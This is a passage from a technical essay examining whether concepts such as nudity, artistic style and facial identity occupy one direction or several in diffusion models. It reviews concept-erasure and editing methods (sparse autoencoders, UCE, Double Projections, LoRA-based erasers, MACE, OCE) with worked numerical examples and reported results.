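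In another experiment, they set groups of features to zero and counted detections by body part. They used six features here and do not explain why the number is not seven. The chest column combines the detector's male and female categories:

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
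| Three chest features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

No single group of features removed nearly all the detections. The chest features reduced detections across the three body parts from 530 to 97, and all six features together reduced them to 7. These interventions act inside the denoiser, so they are better evidence for several dimensions than the CLIP clusters are. But the experiment did not test the best single direction, which might have a component along all six features.

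The features are also less separate than their names suggest. Zeroing the chest features removed two thirds of the armpit detections, even though the armpit features were not zeroed. This may be because the model started to draw clothes, which cover several body parts at once.

The prototypes and these features suggest that nudity is several concepts in different ways. The prototypes represent alternative kinds of picture, such as a sculpture or a studio photograph. The features represent body parts that can appear together in one picture, at different places in the grid. If only one feature is active at each place, the activations form a mixture of one-dimensional features. We can't infer from this that sculptures and photographs need different directions.

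### What a count of features depends on

The count of seven features for nudity depends on the selection rule and the size of the dictionary. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, report much lower counts for other concepts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, and trained dictionaries of 20,480 features on cross-attention blocks at the same positions as those in PEAK. To erase a concept, their method reverses the sign of its features during generation. It used one feature for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. A classifier then failed to recognise the erased style in 97% of images and the erased object in 84%.

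These counts follow from the percentile that Cywiński and Deja chose as a cut-off. In a dictionary of 20,480 features, only one can exceed the 99.999th percentile, two can exceed the 99.995th, and three can exceed the 99.99th. They used the first cut-off for eight objects and the other two for six objects each, which gives an average of (8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3)/20 = 1.9 features per object. They tuned the cut-offs for objects on validation data, so the differences between objects may be meaningful. For styles they always used the 99.999th percentile, which can select only one feature. The method also selects features again at each denoising step, so it may use several different ones while generating an image.

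Features outside the selected set also carried information about a concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained a classifier on an equally small number of random features, it still identified objects much better than chance. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which uses supervised training, attributes a related problem to SAeUron's unsupervised training, which can spread one concept over several features.

Under a percentile rule, the number of features selected depends on the size of the dictionary. Seven features are the top 0.55% of PEAK's 1,280, while the top 0.55% of SAeUron's 20,480 would be 112. Other rules would avoid this problem, but the features also change as the dictionary grows.

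Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With eight features spaced evenly around the circle, an activation can be up to 22.5° from the nearest one, so the reconstruction error can reach 38% of the activation's length. With 80 features, the largest error is 4%. Training therefore favours more features if the dictionary has room for them, even though the circle never occupies more than two dimensions. A larger dictionary can also reduce the number of features used for a concept, because it could include a feature specifically for nudity, while a small one might have to combine general features for skin, torsos and poses.

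One could get a number closer to a dimension by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations, selecting features by their effect on images, and finding the rank of the selected dictionary vectors. A rank that stayed at about seven as the dictionary grew would be better evidence about nudity than a count from one dictionary.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, varied the size of the dictionary but did not count features. Their autoencoder takes its input from a late layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They encode a list of words for nudity, multiply the weights by a negative number, and add the decoded result to the user's prompt embedding. With a dictionary of 3,072 features, this reduced the proportion of images with nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.36%. With larger dictionaries of up to 49,152 features, the proportion was between 0.47% and 0.53%,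 a difference of only a few images. Erasure can therefore stay almost the same while the dictionary grows sixteenfold.

Kim and Ghadiyaram's method uses every feature that the word list activates. They trained the autoencoder with a limit of 32 active features per token but removed the limit for steering because it discarded information that mattered for both erasure and image quality. Thirty-two features evidently did not fully describe nudity, at least in this text encoder.

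Once decoded, however, all those features add up to one vector at each token position, the same for every prompt. Steering with this vector lowered the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts from 87% to 4%. A single steering vector can suppress a concept that occupies several dimensions if it pushes far enough against each of them, so this result is not strong evidence that nudity is a single direction. Shifting a vector by a fixed amount is different from projecting out a direction. In the earlier example with three perpendicular modes, subtracting 0.6 from every coordinate would stop all three, while projecting out any one direction would leave at least one of them working.

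For newer models, the evidence from sparse autoencoders consists mostly of example images. Kim and Ghadiyaram removed nudity from images generated by FLUX.1-dev, using a dictionary of 65,536 features trained on the model's text encoder. Jiang and colleagues show erasures from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Neither paper reports how many features represent nudity in these models.

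## Is a style or an identity a direction, or a point in a larger space?

"Style" can mean an attribute that every picture has, with values such as Cubism, Impressionism or Van Gogh's manner, or it can mean one of those values. Facial identity is also an attribute, and one named person is a value of it. This ambiguity explains part of the disagreement about how many dimensions a style or identity occupies, because an attribute with many values usually needs many dimensions, while a single value may need only one.

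Colour is a simple case. A screen mixes every colour from red, green and blue, so colour needs three dimensions. Orange is a single point in that space, (255, 165, 0), and the vector from mid-grey, (128, 128, 128), to orange is (127, 37, −128).

The offset between any two points is a single vector, so calling Van Gogh's style a direction is trivial unless the same offset works in every context. If adding his name to a prompt moved harbour scenes one way and portraits another, his style would need two directions, even though each prompt has only one offset.

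### When an attribute has its own subspace

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, worked out a condition under which changing an attribute has the same effect whatever else the prompt describes. They use the model's score as the representation:

s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x)

This is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image y most increases its probability given the prompt x. It equals the predicted noise times a factor that depends only on the denoising step, so any diffusion model provides it.

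A prompt rarely fixes every attribute. "A person", for example, leaves the person's sex open. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a probability distribution over the values of each attribute. The subspace of an attribute Z at y is the span of all the differences

s[Q_Z Q_W](y) − s[Q_Z⁰ Q_W](y)

where Q_Z can be any distribution over the attribute's values, Q_Z⁰ is a fixed reference distribution, and Q_W is a fixed distribution over everything else.

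Under Wang and colleagues' condition, causal separability, an image consists of one part that depends on the attribute, one that depends on the other content, and one that depends on neither. The probability is then a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and changing the attribute affects only one term. Sex does not meet this condition across species, because antlers mark a male deer but not a man. When Wang and colleagues used the difference between "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" to make a nurse male, the edit failed.

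If the condition holds, an attribute with L values has at most L − 1 dimensions at each y, because the score of a mixture of values is a weighted average of the scores of the individual values. The limit is much lower if the attribute combines finer attributes that affect the image separately. For example, if style consisted of palette, brushwork and texture, with four values each, the 64 styles would need at most 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 dimensions instead of 63.

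The subspace for a yes/no concept has at most one dimension, but its direction can change with every noisy image and denoising step. Projecting one fixed vector out of the text embedding requires a much stronger assumption than this one-dimensional limit.

To estimate the subspace, Wang and colleagues write prompts that vary only the attribute, subtract the noise prediction for one prompt from the predictions for the others, and keep the leading singular vectors of the differences. For style they used 28 versions of "a portrait of a mathematician", each naming a style from a list that ChatGPT wrote. The estimate therefore can't exceed 27 dimensions, however many style really has. With P as the projection onto the subspace, the edited score is

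s_edit = (I − P) s[original prompt] + P s[new prompt]

They tested this on Stable Diffusion with 49 unlikely combinations of style and subject, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten raters preferred the projection edit in 48% of cases, ordinary prompting in 16%, and a method that adds the style's score without projecting it in 16%. They rejected all three in the remaining 20%. Restricting the edit to a style subspace evidently helped preserve the subject. The comparison did not vary the size of the subspace, so it doesn't show how many dimensions style needs.

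Points between two values can also be meaningful. When Wang and colleagues set the sex component of a nurse's portrait to the average of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", the model generated androgynous figures.

### Building faces from other faces

Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, found something similar for identity in Stable Diffusion. If they blended the token embeddings of two celebrities' names, the model drew a person who could appear in new scenes like any other celebrity. (Token embeddings are the vectors that the text encoder takes as input.)

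They then collected about 1,500 names and kept the 691 that the model could depict reliably. They ran PCA separately on the first and second tokens of the names and kept 512 components of each. They represent a new person as the mean embedding plus a weighted sum of these components, which takes 1,024 coefficients. A small network computes the coefficients from a face-recognition model's description of one photograph.

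The 512 components per token are a tuned setting, like the 16 prototypes for nudity. Similarity to the target face was 0.11 with 64 components, 0.07 with 256, 0.22 with 512 and 0.08 with 768. If identity had about 512 dimensions, we would expect similarity to rise up to 512 components and then level off. The names also vary in ways unrelated to faces, since "Anne" has the same token embedding whatever the person looks like.

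Dravid and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, looked for identity in the weights instead. They fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on ten synthetic images of one face. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank addition to them, called an adapter. Their adapters had rank 1 and applied to the query and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Each adapter has about 100,000 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. They then used PCA on these points to find a smaller space, which they call weights2weights.

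They first sampled random coefficients in this space, which gave adapters for new, realistic people who were not copies of their nearest neighbours in the dataset. They then used linear classifiers to find directions for attributes such as a beard. Moving an adapter along one of these directions changed the person in every image the model generated. Finally, they fitted coefficients to a single photograph to reconstruct the person in it. The reconstructions had an average face similarity of 0.64 across 100 photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.43 with one photograph and 0.69 with several.

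The best number of components depended on the task:

| Task | Too few | Chosen | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an attribute | 100: the goatee edit relied on cues such as skin colour | 1,000 | 10,000: edits could also change eye colour or clothes |
| Reconstructing a person | 1,000: the face was inconsistent | 10,000 | 20,000: the model overfitted to the photograph |

In this space, a person is thus a point specified by thousands of coordinates, while a beard is a direction in which any point can move. But not all those coordinates describe identity. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapters as Data* that the 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 people. If each person had one point, all the points would fit into 9,255 dimensions around their mean. At least 745 of the 10,000 dimensions must therefore come from differences between adapters for the same person.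 Dravid and colleagues had treated photographs of one person as separate identities because the person could look drastically different in them.

Grävinghoff and colleagues also trained a neural network to compress the adapters into a different set of vectors and reconstruct the adapters from them. The first principal component of these vectors explained 3.1% of the variance, the first ten explained 11.9%, and the first 256 explained 40.9%. Identity therefore does not seem to be captured by a handful of dimensions here either, though this variance also includes differences between adapters for the same person. Individual attributes still had usable directions. For example, moving along one vector gradually changed a face from a full head of hair to baldness, both in the compressed vectors and in the original weights.

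Adapters can also share a subspace for reasons unrelated to faces. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, find shared low-dimensional subspaces among about 500 LoRA adapters trained on diverse tasks for the language model Mistral 7B. A shared subspace among face adapters is therefore weak evidence that the subspace represents identity. The edits and samples are better evidence, because they change the faces the model generates.

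Dravid and colleagues report that adding two identities produces a blend of the two people, whereas adding a "Pixar" style adapter to an identity produces that person in that style. Smiling and glasses can also appear together in one face. If adding two offsets produces something in between rather than both concepts at once, the two concepts are probably values of one attribute.

### Artists are not always compact points

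The size of the attribute space is even less certain for styles. *SliderSpace* (2025) splits the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. By FID, these directions produced images closer to those made with real artists' names than 4,388 style names written by language models did. Sixty-four directions can therefore reproduce much of the overall variety. But FID compares whole sets of images, so a good score doesn't show that the directions can reproduce any particular artist.

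*The Art That Poses Back* (2026) measures how far AI pastiches are from the contemporary artworks they imitate, using five neural networks that respond to different aspects of style, such as texture, composition and meaning. The average distance was 0.063 for one network and 0.674 for another. The paper presents the ratio between them as a measure of how multidimensional style is, but this is weak evidence because the networks may use different scales. Still, the idea that style combines several finer attributes fits Wang and colleagues' lower limit on style's dimension.

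It is also unclear whether one artist's works occupy one small region. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, examined 1,799 artworks by 91 artists with an image encoder trained to group works by artist. For 23 artists, the median similarity between pairs of their own works was lower than the median similarity between their works and those of at least one other artist. Pairs of Klimt works, for example, had a median similarity of 0.28, while pairs of one Klimt and one Odilon Redon had a median of 0.30. The total of 23 was fairly stable when Frochte resampled the artworks, but only two of the 23 cases were individually clear.

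Like CLIP's image embeddings, these similarities are computed only from finished images. Frochte also prompted FLUX.1-dev for images of neutral subjects with the phrase "art by" and the name of one of 15 of the artists. For the Japanese printmaker Sharaku, 56% of the images were closer to his works than to those of any other artist. For Van Gogh, Monet and Klimt, the figure was below 3%, not far above the 1.1% expected from random guessing among 91 artists. Some names produced images in the style of a tradition rather than of one person. For the landscape painter Frederic Church, 26% of the images matched him best, but he was among the five best matches for 88%.

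Van Gogh is the standard test case for erasing styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX.1-dev, prompting with his name may not reliably produce his style, so a direction derived from his name could miss much of the model's ability to imitate it.

### Removing one person and removing identity

Suppose that the average face is at (5, 0, 0), where the first entry means "a person" and the other two describe identity. Anna is at (5, 2, 0) and Ben is at (5, 1.2, 1.6), so both are 2 units from the average. Anna's offset points along (0, 1, 0). Projecting it out moves Anna to (5, 0, 0) and Ben to (5, 0, 1.6). Anna has become the average person, while Ben's offset keeps 80% of its length, so he may still be recognisable. (Projecting out Anna's whole vector instead of her offset would also remove most of the entry for "a person", so the contrast with a neutral prompt matters here too.)

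Projecting out both identity dimensions would move everyone to (5, 0, 0). The model could probably still draw people, since Yuan and colleagues found that their mean embedding represents a face, but it could no longer draw them as different individuals. Likewise, erasing the whole style space to remove one artist's style would remove every artist's style.

Removing Anna's direction also shortens other people's offsets, by an amount that depends on how those offsets are arranged. If they pointed in random directions, they would lose on average 10% of their squared length in a ten-dimensional identity space and 0.4% in a 256-dimensional one. People who look like Anna would lose more, as would artists whose style resembles the one being removed. Frochte found that Isaac Levitan's landscapes were, by median similarity, closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to each other, so in that encoder it would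 be hard to remove Levitan and spare Shishkin. Such overlap may be one reason why erasing Van Gogh harmed the other artists' styles more than erasing Monet did in experiments by Chen and colleagues, who aimed to preserve other styles.

Projection also removes a whole line through the average rather than a single point, so someone at (5, −2, 0), whose differences from the average are the opposite of Anna's, would become average too. An eraser could avoid this by acting only on vectors with a positive component in Anna's direction.

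### Why one artist may need several offsets

An artist who worked in several styles is more like an attribute with a few values than a single value. Picasso's Blue Period and Cubist paintings, for example, differ in palette, form and subject. If we count a neutral style and three of his periods as four values, Wang and colleagues' limit allows up to three dimensions at each noisy image, rather than one.

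Whether one direction is good enough depends on how similar the periods are. Suppose that k periods have offsets of equal length and that every pair has cosine similarity c. Projecting out their average leaves each period with this share of its squared length:

1 − (1 + (k − 1)c)/k

With three periods, each keeps 7% of its squared length (26% of its length) when c = 0.9, and 47% of its squared length (68% of its length) when c = 0.3. A single offset could therefore nearly erase a consistent artist's style but leave a changeable artist's style recognisable.

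Wang and colleagues' framework may also explain why an erased artist's style can return when a prompt names a painting. The score for "by Picasso" is a weighted average of the scores for his periods, and the weights depend on which period the noisy image already resembles. The title of a Cubist painting puts nearly all the weight on one period, so its offset can point in a different direction from the offset for "by Picasso". If so, it makes sense to add a direction for each of several paintings, as Chen and colleagues do.

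A person's appearance varies less than Picasso's style, but it still changes with age, hair and lighting. *ID-Cloak* (2025), a method for protecting photographs from being used to personalise a model, represents one person as a core point in the text encoder's output with a Gaussian spread around it. To estimate the spread, it starts several embeddings at the core point and adjusts them to represent different contexts. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) compares prompt embeddings before and after personalisation. The paper interprets the mean of the differences as the subject's identity. The differences vary around this mean mainly along a few directions that depend on the prompt.

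The main offset may still be enough to make a person unrecognisable, even if smaller variations remain. But Nguyen and colleagues' learned tokens for celebrities suggest that one text input is not always enough. Styles may also need more than one direction in the weights. *NP-LoRA* (2025), a method for combining a subject's adapter with a style's adapter, treats a single style as a subspace spanned by several leading singular vectors of its weight change. Disturbing those leading directions changed the style more visibly than disturbing the lesser ones.

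## What does the success of low-rank weight edits show?

Many erasure methods change a model's weights rather than its vectors, often by adding a rank-one matrix. The rank is a property of the edit, and a formula or a designer usually fixes it before anyone looks at an image. So if a rank-one edit stops a model from drawing parachutes, that does not by itself show that parachutes occupy one direction.

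### One input direction, one output direction

A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. Adding the rank-one matrix abᵀ, a column times a row, gives

(W + abᵀ)x = Wx + a(b·x)

The edit changes the output along one direction, a, by an amount set by the dot product of the input with one input direction, b. Let b = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, −1). For the input (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so the output changes by 2a = (6, −2). The input (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to b, so its output stays the same.

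Projecting a unit vector u out of the input is a special case, with b = u and a = −Wu. Other choices of a can do more than projection. In the earlier example with three modes, each one unit along its own axis, projection had to remove two dimensions to stop all three. If W is the identity matrix, adding the rank-one matrix −0.6 × (1, 1, 1)(1, 1, 1)ᵀ moves the first mode to (0.4, −0.6, −0.6) and the others in the same way. Every coordinate is then below the threshold of half a unit, so the model draws none of the modes.

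LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, extends the idea to any rank. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a cheap way to fine-tune language models. The trained addition to W is the product of two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows:

(W + AB)x = Wx + a₁(b₁·x) + … + a_r(b_r·x)

The rows of B are the input directions the edit responds to, and the columns of A are the output directions it changes. A 320 × 768 matrix has 245,760 entries, but a rank-one adapter needs only 320 + 768 = 1,088 numbers, and a rank-four adapter needs 4,352. The designer chooses the rank r before training, mostly to save memory and limit damage to the rest of the model.

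### Why Unified Concept Editing has rank one

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training. It replaces the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers with new ones that map the target's text embedding c to the keys and values the old matrices gave a harmless anchor's embedding c*. For example, "church" might get the keys and values of "temple". The new matrices should also change the outputs for a list of other embeddings, p₁ to p_m, as little as possible.

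Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, write this goal as a sum of squared errors. With one target, it is

‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_j ‖Wp_j − W₀p_j‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix and v* = W₀c* is the anchor's output. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero, so

(Wc − v*)cᵀ + Σ_j (W − W₀)p_j p_jᵀ = 0

Substituting W = W₀ + ΔW and collecting the terms that contain ΔW gives

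ΔW (ccᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ) = (v* − W₀c)cᵀ

Let N be the matrix in brackets on the left. If the embeddings together span the whole input space, N has an inverse, and

ΔW = (v* − W₀c) cᵀN⁻¹

The right-hand side is a column times a row, so the edit has rank one, or rank zero if the target and the anchor already have the same output. The derivation uses no information about what the concept looks like. A parachute, nudity and the whole of Baroque painting would each get a rank-one edit, because the user supplied one embedding for each. With T target embeddings, the same derivation gives a rank of at most T, so the limit on the rank is the number of embeddings the user supplies.

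The least-squares edit is a compromise between erasing the target and preserving the other embeddings' outputs. For example, suppose c = (1, 0) and the embeddings to preserve are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Then cᵀN⁻¹ = (0.82, −0.24). Its dot product with c is 0.82, so the target's output moves 82% of the way to the anchor's. Its dot products with the other two embeddings are 0.30 and −0.24, so the first one's output shifts by 30% of the full distance in the same direction, and the second's by 24% in the opposite direction.

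The effect of an edit also depends on which token embeddings it targets. For a name with several tokens, UCE's published code edits only the last one, so erasing "golf ball" changes "ball" but not "golf". When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used UCE to erase ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, a classifier still found golf balls in 56% of images and cassette players in 12%, but none of the other eight objects in more than 6%. Editing every token of "golf ball" reduced the golf ball figure to 2%, because "golf" carries most of the meaning. That edit can have rank two, but this is not good evidence that the concept of a golf ball is two-dimensional.

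Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so UCE changes 32 matrices. Every one of them receives the same text embedding, however, and UCE uses the same c, c* and N for all of them. Each new matrix is therefore

W = W₀[I + (c* − c)cᵀN⁻¹]

Because the bracketed expression is identical in every layer, editing the 32 matrices has exactly the same effect as applying one rank-one change to the text embedding before it reaches any of them. UCE therefore tests a single direction of the text embedding, which makes it more informative than most weight edits.

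The edit may still not remove a dimension. If it mapped c exactly to c* and left c* unchanged, it would send the difference between them to zero and lose one dimension. When the least-squares solution meets these two conditions only approximately, the matrix in the bracket is usually invertible, so the edit transforms the text embedding without losing any information. This may partly explain why learned tokens so often recover concepts that UCE has erased.

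### Two rank-one edits with different results

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' own method, Double Projections, also has rank one for a single target embedding. It requires the outputs for the preserved embeddings to stay exactly the same, which leads to

ΔW = (v* − W₀c) c_⊥ᵀ / ‖c_⊥‖²

where c_⊥ is the part of c perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings. With the same anchor, this edit writes the same output direction as UCE but reads a different input direction. (The method can also construct the anchor by projecting c onto the span of several safe concepts, but the main object tests used one anchor word per object for both methods.)

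The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, and how many percentage points its accuracy fell on the nine other objects, averaged over ten edits:

| Model and method | Erased object | Fall in accuracy on others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 85.9% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| FLUX, unedited | 90.6% | – |
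| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| FLUX, Double Projections | 1.0% | 0.6 |

On FLUX, both methods edit embedding layers instead of attention blocks. UCE left churches in 63% of images and gas pumps in 73%, while Double Projections left churches in 12% and gas pumps in none. A poor choice of direction in UCE better explains its results on churches than the idea that churches need more than one direction in FLUX. The number of tokens edited could also explain some of the difference for names like "gas pump", but probably not for "church".

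One well-chosen input direction seems to be enough to erase an object requested by name, even in a newer architecture. Styles were harder to erase. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a CLIP-based test still detected the erased artist in 11.7% of images on average after Double Projections and 14.5% after UCE. The figures for Picasso were 26% and 30%. His higher figures fit the idea that a painter with several distinct periods needs several offsets, but the test's labels included "Guernica", "Blue Period" and "geometric art" as well as artists' names, so the choice of labels may explain some of the remaining detections.

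### Adapters trained to erase

The low rank of a trained adapter is more interesting, because training could have failed to find a low-rank edit that worked. In an early example, *Concept Sliders* (2023) trained low-rank (LoRA) adapters that a user could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken an attribute, such as a person's age.

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a rank-one adapter, called SPM, in the linear and convolution layers throughout the U-Net. SPM adds about 0.05% to the U-Net's parameters. To protect other concepts, training penalizes changes to the model's predictions for them, and during generation the adapter acts more weakly on prompts that are less similar to the target concept.

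They also varied the rank while erasing Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, the error rate is how often CLIP failed to recognise Mickey, and the last column uses FID to measure how much images of Snoopy changed:

| Adapter | CLIP error rate for Mickey | Change in Snoopy (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | – |
| Rank 1 | 13.5% | 31.3 |
| Rank 2 | 15.3% | 32.1 |
| Rank 4 | 14.9% | 31.2 |
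| Rank 8 | 16.6% | 32.0 |
| Rank 1, without the two protections | 78.9% | 103.5 |

Lyu and colleagues saw no trend with rank and concluded that one dimension is sufficient. But the last row suggests that something other than rank limited erasure in this experiment. Without the protections, an adapter of the same rank raised the error rate to 79%, so the protections probably kept the other four adapters near 15%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to changes elsewhere in the picture, such as the background, and their example images do show Mickey disappearing at every rank. Even so, this is a weak test of whether more dimensions help, because it covers only one character and the score hardly changes.

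Their other results show that an adapter's rank barely reflects the breadth of the concept it erases. A rank-one adapter erased *The Starry Night*, a single memorised picture. On a similarity scale used to detect copies, images prompted by its title scored only 0.09 against the original model's version, while Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* scored 0.84. Another rank-one adapter erased Van Gogh's style as a whole. CLIP's score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 74 to 52 for Van Gogh, but only from 70 to 69 for Picasso. A painting and a painter's whole output surely don't have the same number of dimensions, yet both adapters have rank one. In SDXL examples, a rank-one adapter also removed Snoopy from detailed scenes.

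Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase many concepts at once. They observed that a text encoder spreads a word's meaning over other tokens in the prompt. They could still generate a puppy after replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the prompt's end. Their first step is therefore a least-squares edit much like UCE's, except that it changes the keys and values of the words around the target. For example, the other words in a prompt about an airplane get the keys and values they would have if the prompt were about the sky.

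MACE then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept on the key and value matrices. The training images depict the concept, and the loss penalises attention from the image region showing the concept to the tokens naming it. A final least-squares step merges all the adapters into one set of weights. After MACE erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face classifier recognised them in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%. The classifier's accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. The first step alone left the erased celebrities recognisable in 67.8% of images, so most of the reduction came from the adapters. MACE also reduced detections of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 743 to 111.

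### Thirty celebrities in one adapter

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the only other comparison of ranks here. Its method, SuPLoRA, trains one adapter for a group of related concepts, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "birds", or 30 celebrities under "people". The method aims to erase every member of the group while keeping the model able to draw the broader category.

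To do this, they set the rows of B, the input directions the adapter responds to, before training. They run SVD on text embeddings of descriptions of the category, choose directions perpendicular to the leading singular directions, then freeze B and train only A. If an embedding of "a bird" lies entirely in the span of those leading directions, the adapter has no effect on it, whatever the values of A.

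They erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using adapters of five different ranks:

| Rank | Erased concepts still recognised | CLIP match for broader categories | Share of the category matrix retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 25.4 | 89.79% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 26.1 | 98.01% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 26.2 | 98.53% |
| 7 | 6.7% | 26.2 | 98.75% |
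| 9 | 6.7% | 26.2 | 98.85% |

The percentages in the last column come from a matrix that describes the category the method tries to preserve, with the category's leading directions removed. They don't show that one direction contains about 90% of a concept and three contain 98%, or how many dimensions a macaw or a celebrity has. The extra directions made the broader categories easier to preserve, but erasure was no better at rank nine than at rank one.

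Rank one worked strikingly well for groups. A single direction could not describe the faces of 30 people, who differ in far more than one way. Tu and colleagues merge the adapters for the different groups at the end, so the final edit can have a higher rank, but a rank-one adapter for the celebrities adds at most one direction to each matrix. The adapter evidently does not need to represent the faces. It could work by detecting something that the 30 names have in common and reducing the attention they receive, which the training loss, borrowed from MACE, rewards.

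The result also applies only to the tested prompts, which had the form "a photo of the" followed by the concept's name. The test included no paraphrases or learned tokens.

### From rank to dimension

If a rank-one adapter erases a concept, changing one input direction and one output direction in each edited matrix was enough to change the behaviour in the test. A smaller edit, perhaps in fewer layers, might also have worked, so the rank is only an upper bound on the rank this type of edit needs in these matrices and against these prompts. The example with three modes shows that it doesn't bound the number of directions that projection would have to remove.

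The number of edited matrices matters at least as much as the rank of each edit. UCE's edits respond to the same text direction in all 32 key and value matrices, but a trained adapter can learn a different direction for each matrix. Thirty-two rank-one edits can therefore respond to up to 32 independent directions of the text embedding. Suppose a concept has three modes, and each needs contributions from every layer to appear in the image. Three layers could then each block a different mode, and every edit would have rank one even though the concept has three dimensions.

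One could check this by stacking the changes to the 32 key and value matrices vertically, since they all take the same text embedding as input, and finding the rank of the resulting matrix. For UCE with one target embedding, the rank would be one. For a rank-one LoRA adapter, it could be from one to 32, and the stacked matrix's singular values would show how evenly the adapter uses those directions. This rank would be a better number to report than r.

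Adapters that add a concept support the same conclusion. Dravid and colleagues trained face adapters that all had rank one, yet reconstructing a person took thousands of coordinates. Even with low rank in each matrix, faces could still differ from one another in many ways.

Preventing text from evoking a concept also takes a smaller edit than removing the model's ability to draw it. Changing one direction in the keys may be enough to make every image location attend less to a concept's token, even if the token's value describes a face in detail. In MACE, training only the keys reduced recognition of the 100 erased celebrities to 12.7%, while retained celebrities were still recognisable in 80.5% of images. Training only the values for the same number of steps reduced recognition of the erased celebrities to 0.8%, but the figure for retained celebrities fell to 38.7%. Blocking attention was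 therefore slightly less thorough but did much less damage. It can also leave other prompts that evoke the concept, and both MACE and SPM failed to stop the titles of Van Gogh's paintings from evoking his style.

The rank sweeps could give better evidence about dimension if they edited the text embedding in one place, kept the damage to other concepts constant, and tested paraphrases, painting titles and learned tokens not used in training. The sweeps for SPM and SuPLoRA used only prompts that name the concept, and on those prompts rank one does about as well as any higher rank.

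### Rotating the weights instead

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OCE, a method that multiplies a weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix P instead of adding a low-rank matrix. This rotates or reflects all the outputs together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. The difference PW − W can have a high rank, so the method does not show how many directions a concept occupies.

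They motivate the rotation with a small experiment on images of a cat. Halving every entry of the key and value matrices had a negligible effect, while a small shared rotation changed what the model drew. They infer that a concept depends on the directions of the weight vectors and hardly on their lengths. But halving every entry leaves the relative sizes of the components unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the component along the concept's direction became smaller, which is what projection does.

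The first version of OCE works with single vectors, like UCE. It uses an SVD to directly compute the rotation that brings each target's output closest to its anchor's while moving other outputs as little as possible. With many targets, these goals conflict, so the final version compares the subspace spanned by all the targets' outputs with the subspace spanned by all the anchors' outputs. It discourages the rotated target subspace from extending outside the anchor subspace, but still treats each concept to be preserved individually.

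Sun and colleagues compared the versions by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Erasure | Preservation | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vectors | Single vectors | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| Subspace | Subspace | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Subspace | Single vectors | 3.4% | 94.4% |

Using subspaces improved the results, but the experiment involved 100 celebrities at once. The target subspace is the span of the embeddings the user supplies, and the embeddings of 100 different names will span many dimensions. The improvement therefore doesn't imply that any one celebrity needs a subspace. Sun and colleagues describe the vector version as effective for single concepts.

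OCE shows more clearly that an edit can suppress a concept without removing any dimensions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changes only the key matrices, so the values keep everything they contained about the concept. It rotates the keys, which preserves the distance between the keys of any two text embeddings, so a classifier trained on the new keys could detect the concept as well as one trained on the old keys. Yet across ten object classes, CLIP recognised the erased object in only 2.7% of images on average, and the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts for nudity fell from 98% to 5%. The edit apparently works by breaking the match between the keys and the image's queries.

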